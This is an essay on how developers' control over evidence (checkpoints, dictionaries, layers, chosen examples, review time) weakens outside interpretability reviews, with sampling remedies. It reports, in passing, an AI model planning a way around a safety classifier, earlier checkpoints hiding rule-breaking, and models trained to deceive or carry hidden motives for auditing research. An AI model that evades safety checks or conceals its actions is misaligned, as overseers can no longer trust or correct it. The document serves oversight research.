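# Developer control over scope, artifacts and timing in interpretability review

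## What an interpretability review examines and who decides what it sees

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained model computes between its input and its output, and what the intermediate results represent. Developers have recently begun to offer its findings as evidence about safety. Some of this evidence appears in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first to use interpretability tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic tried several interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment, the part of the card that covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

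In an interpretability review, a developer lets an outside person or body, the reviewer, examine its claims about a model's internal workings. Reviewers of a proprietary model rarely bring their own evidence. The developer holds the model, the tools and the records, and usually decides which of them to share.

For example, suppose a developer publishes the claim "this model has no active feature for deceiving its user" and invites a reviewer to check it.

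### From activations to a published sentence

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer of the model then changes in turn. The numbers at a given layer are called its activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. When a model processes "Bridge" in "the Golden Gate Bridge", it computes one list at the tenth layer and a different one at the eleventh, and no single number in either list has to represent "bridge".

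Many researchers work on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a particular pattern across many of the numbers. A direction that stands for a concept is called a feature. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for very many nearly perpendicular directions, so a model could hold far more features than there are numbers in its activations. That would explain why nobody can identify the features by reading one number at a time.

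A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The first half of the autoencoder takes the activations $x$ and computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for each feature, setting negative values to zero. The second half rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$, plus a constant $b$:

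$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the use of many features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The resulting set of features is called a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues made dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

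The features in a new dictionary are numbered directions without names. To name a feature, researchers read the passages on which it is strongest, or have a language model describe them. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with passages from the 20 that activated it most strongly. They named one feature for the Golden Gate Bridge because it responded most strongly to mentions of the bridge, though it also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Their other labels include secrecy, manipulation, and "biding time / hiding strength". Because a label summarizes the passages with the strongest activations, it fits weak activations less well.

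The developer in the invented case now runs the model on a set of conversations, checks the features whose labels relate to deceiving a user, finds none above some level, and publishes. The full claim would be that in this version of the model, at this layer, no feature in this dictionary that the developer's labels connect with deceiving a user rose above this level on these conversations, but the published sentence omits all of these qualifications.

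It rightly keeps the word "active", because a model that has learned from novels and news reports will almost certainly have features for lying. Templeton and colleagues found some and warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They thought it more interesting to ask when such features activate, which depends on the text someone gives the model.

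Probes and steering could also bear on the claim. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from two kinds of examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and then apply to new text. Researchers must decide beforehand what a probe will detect, whereas they can use an autoencoder to find features they hadn't thought to look for. Steering means changing the strength of a feature while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set the secrecy feature to five times its maximum, the model's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user.

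Steering a feature can also have the opposite effect to the one its label suggests. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes an experiment on a transcript in which the model had been searching for credentials it did not have. When researchers amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" at moderate strength, the model searched less because it refused the task more often. Anthropic attributes this to the feature carrying a negative connotation along with its content. A reviewer who saw only the label and the passages that activated the feature most would probably have predicted more searching.

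### Types of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted the access that outsiders get into types, with terms from software testing:

- **Black-box access** lets the outsider write inputs and read outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inside, for instance some activations, or the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
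- **White-box access** is full access to the system: weights, activations, gradients (which show how a small change in an internal number would change the result) and the ability to train the model further.
- **Outside-the-box access** gives information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the findings of internal tests.

They also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which an outsider can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Elsewhere in the paper they use "white-box" more loosely to mean access to inner workings such as weights, activations and gradients. The looser sense suits interpretability reviews, because much of the work can be done with activations alone.

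A reviewer checking the invented claim with black-box access could try to catch the model in an untruth but could not observe any feature. White-box access would let the reviewer run the dictionary on new conversations, fit a probe, or train a second dictionary. With outside-the-box access, the reviewer might find an internal memo about a deception feature that fired on an earlier version of the model.

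The division into access types leaves out who selects the evidence. A reviewer who receives activations from fifty conversations chosen by the developer and one who receives activations from fifty conversations she chose herself both have grey-box access, but only the second can search for problems. Casper and colleagues mention narrow scope and selective disclosure by companies in an appendix on what else can spoil an audit, but their access types don't reflect this problem. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) refined the scheme by treating model access, information about the model and time separately. They list versions from different points in training among the things a developer may grant. They mention selection only in passing, noting that stable access for outsiders keeps developers from cherry-picking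 their best runs.

### What the developer decides

Casper and colleagues argue that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit what outsiders may see. In that case, the developer normally chooses the questions, model version, dictionary, layers, examples, tools and time. Each choice affects a different part of the invented claim.

The review question determines what would count as a counterexample. "Deceiving its user" leaves out deception aimed at a monitoring system or at the developer. In one Mythos Preview episode, a safety classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous actions, stopped the model from writing a risky setting into a script, and the model then planned a way around the block. Anthropic reports that features related to secrecy and evasion were active as the model wrote the plan, although the text mentioned neither. Another of Anthropic's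 tools suggested that the model represented its workaround as legitimate, so the episode is hard to classify. A reviewer asked only about deception of users might never read the transcript.

The developer also chooses which version of the model the words "this model" refer to. Developers save a model's weights many times during training, and each save is a checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports evaluations of the final snapshot with its safeguards, unless it specifies otherwise; there is also a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Behaviour can differ between checkpoints. In a few transcripts from earlier versions of Mythos Preview, the model broke a rule and then obscured what it had done, and features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active as it did so. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the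 final version. The invented claim could therefore be true of one checkpoint and false of another with the same model name.

If reviewers find no feature for a concept, they have shown only that the dictionary they searched lacks one. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Similarly, a model may represent something about deceiving users that has no separate feature in a given dictionary. The findings also depend on which layer is examined. For some prompts, the researchers found little of interest in the middle layer and suspected that most of the relevant computation took place earlier or later in the model.

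Which features count as "active" depends in turn on which conversations are examined, and which parts of them. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a LessWrong post, compared the concealing and confessing answers of a model that Anthropic had deliberately made deceptive. It found forty-three features that distinguished the two when it measured only the assistant's replies, but the effect disappeared when it pooled measurements over whole conversations. Although the experiment is modest and covers one artificial model, both results came from the same model and dictionary.

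The tools limit what a reviewer can find, even with the right model and the right text. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn activations into readable sentences. In one test, an auditor tried to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a small model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools available. The sentences can be wrong, and some describe details that do not occur in the text, so Anthropic tries to corroborate them by independent methods before fully trusting them. A reviewer who received only the sentences from a developer would have no means of corroborating them.

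Time also limits what a reviewer can do. Anthropic notes that the output of older tools such as sparse autoencoders needs careful interpretation by trained researchers, and a reviewer new to a dictionary of features must first learn its quirks. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that evaluators usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed tests in three weeks or less. With so little time, a reviewer of the invented claim would most likely read the developer's evidence and check that it is consistent.

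### Confirming a claim and testing it

Evidence can be internally consistent and still give little indication of whether the claim is true. A reviewer tests a claim by running a check that could have produced evidence against it. If the result would have been the same whether the claim was true or false, the reviewer has confirmed what the developer found but has not tested the claim.

Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python code. They thought it might represent errors in code, but it might also have been a detector of misspellings in general. To test this, they gave the model the same misspelling in an ordinary English sentence, where a general detector should have fired. The feature did not fire. If it had, that would have been evidence against their interpretation. Testing twenty more Python bugs could not have distinguished the two interpretations,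 since the feature would be expected to fire on them under either one.

Casper and colleagues describe a test that is closer to the invented claim because it also concerns an absence. An auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Even-handed answers are weak evidence that it does not. Stronger evidence would be that a classifier with access to the model's internal representations could not tell whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, because a model that does not represent the difference can hardly act on it. If the classifier was good, its failure carries some weight because it might well have succeeded.

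A developer might give a reviewer thirty transcripts in which the model answered honestly, along with a display showing no active deception features. The display would look the same whether the dictionary's deception features worked perfectly or the dictionary had none. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer needs transcripts in which the model does mislead someone, to check whether a deception feature activates. If the feature stays inactive during a known deception, its inactivity elsewhere is very weak evidence of honesty.

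A claim that a concept is absent rests on a feature's sensitivity, meaning that the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues distinguish this from specificity, meaning that the concept is present when the feature is active. They measured specificity for a handful of features but said they had more difficulty quantifying sensitivity, which is a weakness in the evidence for claims of absence.

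One of their case studies suggests how an inactive feature could mislead a reviewer. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a model of its type cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. Just before the untrue answer, they noticed a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they amplified it, the model produced the word and explained that it could not forget. A reviewer who could see only features with "deception" in the label might have missed this feature.

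A developer can give reviewers only confirming evidence without intending to mislead them. Research teams show what worked, and someone has to choose which features to present from a dictionary of up to 34 million. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched for features using prompts about a particular concept and presented what they found. They picked their first four features because the interpretations were straightforward, and they called one of their worked examples "somewhat cherry-picked". They also scored random samples of features and said which results came from those samples. If the developer passes on the worked examples without saying how they were chosen, the reviewer cannot tell whether the features are typical or unusually good.

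## When the developer picks the examples

Suppose a developer has labelled 10,000 features and 6,000 of the labels are right. Nobody outside the company knows how many are correct. The developer sends a reviewer 50 features whose labels hold up well. The reviewer checks them carefully and agrees with every label.

This result doesn't help the reviewer judge whether the accuracy across all 10,000 labels is, say, 60% or 95%. At 60%, the developer has 6,000 right labels from which to pick 50. At 95%, it has 9,500. In both cases the reviewer sees 50 right labels out of 50 with probability 1. The ratio of the two probabilities (the likelihood ratio) is therefore 1, and the reviewer has no more reason to believe in 95% than before. The developer didn't lie and the reviewer did check the labels, but the developer's choice of examples had already determined the result.

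Now suppose the reviewer draws the 50 features at random. If the labels' accuracy is $a$, each drawn feature's label is correct with probability $a$, so the probability of a perfect score is very nearly $a^{50}$. That is 0.077 at 95% accuracy and about 8 in a trillion at 60%.

| How the 50 features were chosen | Right labels | Probability at 95% accuracy | Probability at 60% accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
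|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's pick of right ones | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random draw | 50 | 0.077 | 8 in a trillion | 9.5 billion |
| Random draw | 47 | 0.22 | 5 in 100 million | 4.7 million |

Even if 95% of the labels are right, a random sample has no mistakes only about one time in thirteen. The reviewer would usually find two or three. A random sample with three mistakes is still strong evidence that more than 60% of the labels are right. A sample the developer selected doesn't provide that evidence, even if it has no mistakes and therefore looks better in a report.

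### How many items to draw

An accuracy of 95% may be good enough for browsing a dictionary and far too low for a safety claim. A reviewer who worries about rarer failures needs a larger sample. If a fraction $p$ of the items is bad, one random draw misses the bad ones with probability $1-p$, and $n$ draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, that probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

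$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 1\%$ the reviewer needs 299 items, and for $p = 0.1\%$ she needs 2,995.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when she finds nothing wrong. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small, a clean sample of $n$ items rules out, at the 95% level, a failure rate above roughly $3/n$. The bound is about 6% for 50 clean draws and about 1% for 300.

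Random draws are much less useful for finding a handful of dangerous items. If ten features in a dictionary of a million are dangerous, a reviewer who draws 3,000 at random has only about a 3% chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95% chance, she would have to examine about 259,000 features, more than a quarter of the dictionary. By the $3/n$ bound, 3,000 clean draws suggest that fewer than about 1,000 of the million features are dangerous, which is still true when there are ten. But a single feature could falsify a claim such as "this model has no active feature for deceiving its user". Plain random sampling therefore suits claims about the general quality of a developer's evidence but does little to support claims of absence.

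### Labels that depend on the text

The calculation is based on the assumption that the reviewer can tell a right label from a wrong one. She can easily misjudge a label if the developer also picks the passages she uses to check it.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a single neuron can seem to represent different things depending on which texts are used to study it. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia sentences, its top examples began with dates and reported events. In novels, they included characters taking objects out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Anyone who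 saw only one collection would have labelled the neuron with some confidence and missed the other patterns.

The researchers then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. Annotators looked for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and for 14% of the random sets. They found one for 82% of randomly generated directions, which there is no reason to think the model uses. The neurons showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections.

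Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction in a collection are therefore likely to resemble one another. A reader sees the resemblance and attributes it to the neuron.

The sample is small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), BERT is old, and its neurons are not dictionary features. Using more varied text can also partly address the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that predict one particular next word, and defends its results on the grounds that its corpus is deliberately mixed. It concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

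Later work suggests that sparse autoencoders have not removed the difficulty. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that a feature may activate in several distinct situations, and that its description depends largely on which of them supplies the top examples. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining around 71% of the variance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that a network might not use a feature at all, even if a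 verbal description fits it well.

A developer can fairly easily put together a persuasive page of examples. One who sorts features by how convincing their passages look, and sends the top 50, may include poor labels without noticing.

### What the developers' circuit papers report

Developers also present circuits, which are accounts of how parts of a model work together to produce a behaviour. Anthropic's researchers have been fairly open about how they select these examples. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others as the model answered one prompt. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples success cases and "a biased sample". In a case study of rhyme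 planning, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they could not tell whether the tool had missed the features or the model had not planned.

At a success rate of one-quarter, the chance that ten prompts drawn at random by a reviewer would all yield a satisfying graph is $0.25^{10}$, about one in a million. A developer looking for ten good graphs would need about forty attempts to find them. Someone who saw those ten graphs without knowing the success rate might well conclude that the method nearly always works.

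The prompts on which the method fails may also differ from the rest, since the tool may be unable to take apart the computation that matters for safety. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problem in a model with their methods would justify only a very modest update against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

As a precaution, the researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring what happened when they suppressed or boosted them. They also tried to choose each case before running these follow-up experiments. The results could therefore have contradicted their interpretation. This makes the chosen cases more credible, but it has no bearing on the prompts they left out.

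In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report the kind of figure a reviewer would want. They built a more interpretable replacement for a small 18-layer model and tested it on randomly sampled prompts. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude uninteresting ones. This is also selection, but they state the rule, so readers can allow for it.

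The choice of analysis settings can also introduce selection. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, uses for the simple task of working out which of two people in a sentence is the recipient of something. He ran the search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published implementations, and used a fixed rule to turn the resulting circuits into formal statements. Of the 7,561 combinations that gave a statement, two picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

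Some of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the rate fell to 27.1%. His single-author preprint covers one small model and one task, and he says nobody has tested whether the result holds for larger models. Still, it suggests that a developer who can choose among reasonable settings may also be able to choose among conclusions.

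### Detecting selection afterwards

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied whether a reviewer could let the developer choose and look for signs of bias later, though for a simpler kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for a model to decide otherwise, for instance that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned €10,000 more. One decision usually has many valid explanations of this kind, so a lender could quote the one about income and omit one involving gender.

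In one example, a provider claims to report whichever explanation changes the fewest attributes, but secretly avoids any that involves sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the code and the stated rule compares the reported explanations with the best available ones. She finds no problems in the first ten cases, but checking the first hundred would reveal eight in which the provider passed over a better explanation. A random ten of those hundred would miss all eight about 42% of the time, so ten cases were too few regardless of who chose them.

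The researchers also compared runs that could use every attribute with runs that could not use the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 pairs, the restricted run scored better on the number of changed attributes. Random variation between runs was large enough to hide the restriction.

Reproducing the provider's work does not solve this. An auditor who reruns the stated procedure and gets the same explanation learns that the procedure could have produced it, but not how many other runs the provider made and set aside. Hinns and colleagues conclude that rules fixed in advance are a better safeguard than detection afterwards. Their experiments concern small models on tabular data, but the argument about unreported runs applies directly to features and circuits.

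### The antidepressant trials

Medicine offers a rare case in which outsiders could compare the selected evidence with nearly all of it. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues matched the trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for twelve antidepressants with what had appeared in journals. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, this worked because the FDA's files cover every trial that a company registered in support of marketing approval, published or not, and because the regulator's review leaves less room for distorting the analysis.

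*Reporting bias in medical research* gives the breakdown for 74 trials. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, leaving three that a reader could recognize as failures. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen positive results in 94% of them, while the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look more effective, with an overall effect size 32% larger.

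The drugs still showed some benefit in the full data, so the selection had exaggerated a real effect. Readers could not have corrected for this by reducing every drug's effect size by the same percentage. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that effect sizes fell by 10% for fluoxetine and by 41% for nefazodone when researchers used the FDA's data instead of the journals'. Fluoxetine had no unpublished trials, so its 10% drop must come from differences between what the articles reported about its trials and what the FDA had on file. Similarly, a developer could give a reviewer every feature in a dictionary and still mislead them by choosing which passages to show for each one.

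Clinical trials are an imperfect comparison for interpretability. A trial is expensive, involves many people outside the company and is hard to conceal, whereas a researcher can analyze a model in an afternoon and forget about it. This probably makes selection easier in interpretability. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has yet to establish a standard system for auditing experiments, so there is less to check the selection against.

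### Can a wary reviewer correct for selection?

A sensible reviewer may seem not to need a complete file, because she knows that the developer wants to look good and can discount what it sends.

The economist Paul Milgrom formalized this idea in 1981. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods and can conceal it but cannot lie about it. Buyers will assume that a silent seller has something to hide, and will value its goods at the average for silent sellers. The best of the silent sellers then does better by disclosing. That lowers the average for the rest, which gives the next best seller a reason to disclose, and so on, so buyers' suspicion is enough to make all but the worst sellers disclose.

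For the 10,000 labels, the reviewer would assume that every label she has not seen is wrong. If the developer sent her 50 correct labels, she would estimate the accuracy at 0.5%. A developer with 6,000 correct labels would send her all of them to avoid such a low estimate.

Selected evidence can be better than random evidence. University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* uses the example of an exam in which the examiner can either ask questions at random or let the candidate choose from a larger batch. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic sample selection*, show that the better option for the examiner depends on how the data are distributed. Let $F(x\mid\theta)$ be the probability of a score no higher than $x$ when the true quality is $\theta$, and $f$ the corresponding density. If the ratio $f/F$ grows faster with quality at high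 scores than at low ones (log-supermodularity), selection always helps the examiner, while in the opposite case it always harms her.

Selection can help a reviewer when scores follow a bell curve around the true quality. Suppose feature scores have a standard deviation of one point around a dictionary's average. A single random score is off by about a point. The best of 100 scores is on average 2.5 points above the dictionary's average, but it varies by only about 0.43 points between batches. A reviewer who knows that a score is the best of 100 can subtract 2.5 and get a more precise estimate of the dictionary's average than a random score would give.

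The correction depends on knowing that the developer picked the best of 100 scores. The best of 10 scores lies about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9 points. If the developer shows a feature with a score of 8, the dictionary's average could be about 6.5 or just over 4, depending on whether the developer looked through 10 features or 10,000. A reviewer who does not know how many features there were to choose from cannot tell which average is right, so the gain in precision does not help her.

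Milgrom's argument fails for a similar reason. It requires the buyer to know that the seller has the information. A developer that sends 50 labels may have checked 10,000 and found many errors, or it may have checked only those 50. If the reviewer assumes that any developer sending 50 labels is hiding failures, she is unfair to one that checked only 50 and has nothing further to disclose, but if she doesn't, a developer that is hiding failures can go undetected. To tell the two cases apart, she needs a list of what the developer has checked.

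Even a full count of the labels may not be enough if the reviewer has room for only 50 of them. Each label is either right or wrong, so a developer with 60% accuracy and one with 95% accuracy can both fill the 50 places with right ones. The likelihood ratio between the two developers is then 1, however suspicious the reviewer is and even if she knows that 10,000 labels exist. To tell them apart, she has to choose the items herself.

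People also seem to be worse at discounting selected evidence than the theory predicts. In an experiment in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, some participants played researchers who could manipulate the selection of a sample, and others played evaluators who decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicts, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

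### Drawing from an inventory

The remedy starts with an inventory, a complete list of the artifacts that exist, which gives the total that the wary reviewer lacked. The developer makes this list and commits to it before the reviewer chooses anything. A dictionary is easy to inventory because its features are numbered, so a gap would show. The developer can commit to the list by sending the reviewer a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered an entry.

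Lists of experiments are harder to verify. Mahale's settings and Hinns's unreported runs show why the inventory should include failed prompts, abandoned analyses and alternative settings, but no hash can show that someone remembered to enter them. The developer would need software that logs each run when it starts, before anyone knows the result. The reviewer could then compare the log with other traces, such as records of computer use. She might still miss something, but a researcher would have to leave a run out of the log deliberately.

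Next, the reviewer draws a random sample that the developer cannot predict, called a reviewer-drawn sample. If the developer's staff knew which 50 features she would pick, they could improve those 50 labels and leave the rest alone. The developer therefore fixes the inventory before the reviewer generates the random numbers. She can also take the numbers from a public source, such as a lottery result on an agreed later date, so that both sides can verify the draw.

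Before the draw, the two sides should also write down what will count as a correct label, a commitment scientists call preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes its purpose as limiting the freedom to adjust hypotheses and analyses after seeing the data. In interpretability, it is tempting to rescue a failed label by rewording it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical thresholds because a claim that misses one has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker claim.

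Recent studies suggest what such a criterion might contain. To avoid relying on the top examples, *DECODE* (2026) divided each feature's activating passages into four bands by strength and took five from each. A reviewer can also ask whether the label predicts when the feature does not activate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested each feature on up to 50 passages that activated it and 50 random ones that did not, plus a harder set in which a similar feature was active but the one under test was not. Bolukbasi's result suggests also mixing some random directions in with the real features without telling the people who judge the labels. If they accept labels for many of the random directions, their approval of the real features' labels is weak evidence that those labels are correct.

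A simple random draw would usually still miss all ten bad features in a million. To find them, the reviewer divides the inventory into groups, called strata, and samples the important ones more heavily. Suppose all ten lie in a stratum of 2,000 features that seem relevant to deception. If she draws 500 features from that stratum, she has about a 94% chance of finding at least one of the ten. With 3,000 draws from the whole dictionary, her chance is about 3%.

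This works only if the stratum contains the bad features, which it may not if the reviewer builds it from the developer's labels. A deception feature labeled "formal correspondence" would end up among the ordinary ones. She therefore needs some strata that do not depend on labels. One could hold rarely active features, which a sample of typical text would mostly miss, and another could hold the features with the greatest effect on the model's output. The study of massive activations similarly compared, for a different purpose, the 100 features whose removal did the most damage with 100 random active ones. To find failures that no stratum covers, the reviewer has to search with her own inputs.

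Heavier sampling of some strata distorts the overall average, so she weights each stratum by its size. If stratum $h$ holds $N_h$ of the $N$ items and a fraction $\hat a_h$ of its sample is right, the estimate for the whole inventory is

$$\hat a = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat a_h$$

Suppose a reviewer samples 100 of 9,500 ordinary features and 100 of 500 high-risk ones, and finds that 90 of the ordinary labels and 60 of the high-risk labels are right. Weighted by group size, her estimate of overall accuracy is 88.5%, although only 75% of the labels she checked were right. She should report the 60% separately, because a safety claim depends on the high-risk features.

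Finally, the developer will sometimes refuse to show an item that the reviewer has drawn, perhaps for a good reason, such as that the passages contain private conversations or instructions for making a weapon. The reviewer should record the refusal and the reason, and should not accept a substitute. If substitutes were allowed, a developer whose labels are 60% right could replace the 20 or so wrong ones in a sample of 50 with right ones, and the reviewer would again find 50 out of 50 right. When refusals are recorded instead, they widen the range that the reviewer reports. If the developer withholds 5 of the 50 and the other 45 are right, she reports that between 90% and 100% of the sample was right. If it withholds 20 and the other 30 are right, the range is 60% to 100%, which includes the 60% she was trying to rule out.

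## When the developer picks the dictionary and the layers

A reviewer who draws 50 features at random still draws them from a dictionary that the developer made. The developer chose the layer, the number of features (the dictionary's width), how many features could be active at once (its sparsity), the text to run through the model, and the seed, a number that fixes the random starting point of training. Each choice affects which features she can draw. If the developer trained several dictionaries and shared only one, random sampling doesn't correct for that selection.

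### Same data, different features

Even the seed, which looks like the least important of these choices, can change which features a dictionary learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether two training runs on the same activations find the same features, only numbered differently. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed.

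To compare the dictionaries, they paired each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder, so they did the pairing once for each. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

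About 35% of the features in each of the nine dictionaries trained for the small model appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in a dictionary trained with another seed responded to characters inside longer words. If the developer in the invented case had two dictionaries and only one contained a feature for deceiving users, it could share the other, and the reviewer would not find that feature however she sampled.

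Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and measured how often each feature had a close match in the other dictionaries. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%.

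Unstable features seem to matter less on average. The researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones from the reconstruction, because unstable features are less active. Even so, removing the unstable features made the model's next-word predictions only slightly worse. Many unstable features responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same region of activation space, so the runs may have captured the same information and divided it up differently.

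This is a good reason not to dismiss a dictionary just because some of its features depend on the seed, but it is less reassuring for a safety claim. A feature that is active in a few conversations in a million can be important and still have almost no effect on average prediction. Unstable features were also active on fewer tokens than stable ones (0.18% against 0.44%). A feature for a rare kind of deception could plausibly be unstable too, though experiments on GPT-2 can't settle that.

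A conclusion can also hold even if the features behind it change. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations. Dictionaries with different seeds had a mean similarity of only about 0.35, but the study's measure of causal localization was stable across trained networks. A reviewer with two dictionaries should therefore check whether the features match and whether the developer's conclusion holds in both.

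*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports much higher stability for dictionaries for PaliGemma 2, a Google model for images and text. With a new seed and data order, 84% of features kept a similarity of at least 0.9. However, over 99.5% of the features also kept the same index. Independent random starts would scramble the indices, so both runs probably began from the same dictionary.

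### Width, sparsity, text and layer

Wider dictionaries tend to be less reproducible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match under a new seed fell from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 features to 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the widest also let twice as many features be active at once. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. With TopK, a common design that keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token, the average similarity between learned and true directions fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. Their own training method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings and gave more consistent dictionaries on real models, so better methods may remove some of the instability.

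The problem with a small dictionary is that it leaves things out. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary gives a unique and complete list of basic features. They showed that dictionaries are incomplete by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. They also trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another and found that the features of large dictionaries were often combinations of features from a smaller one, so they are not basic units either. They suggest choosing the dictionary's width to suit the task, which is sensible for research but leaves a developer under review with a lot of freedom.

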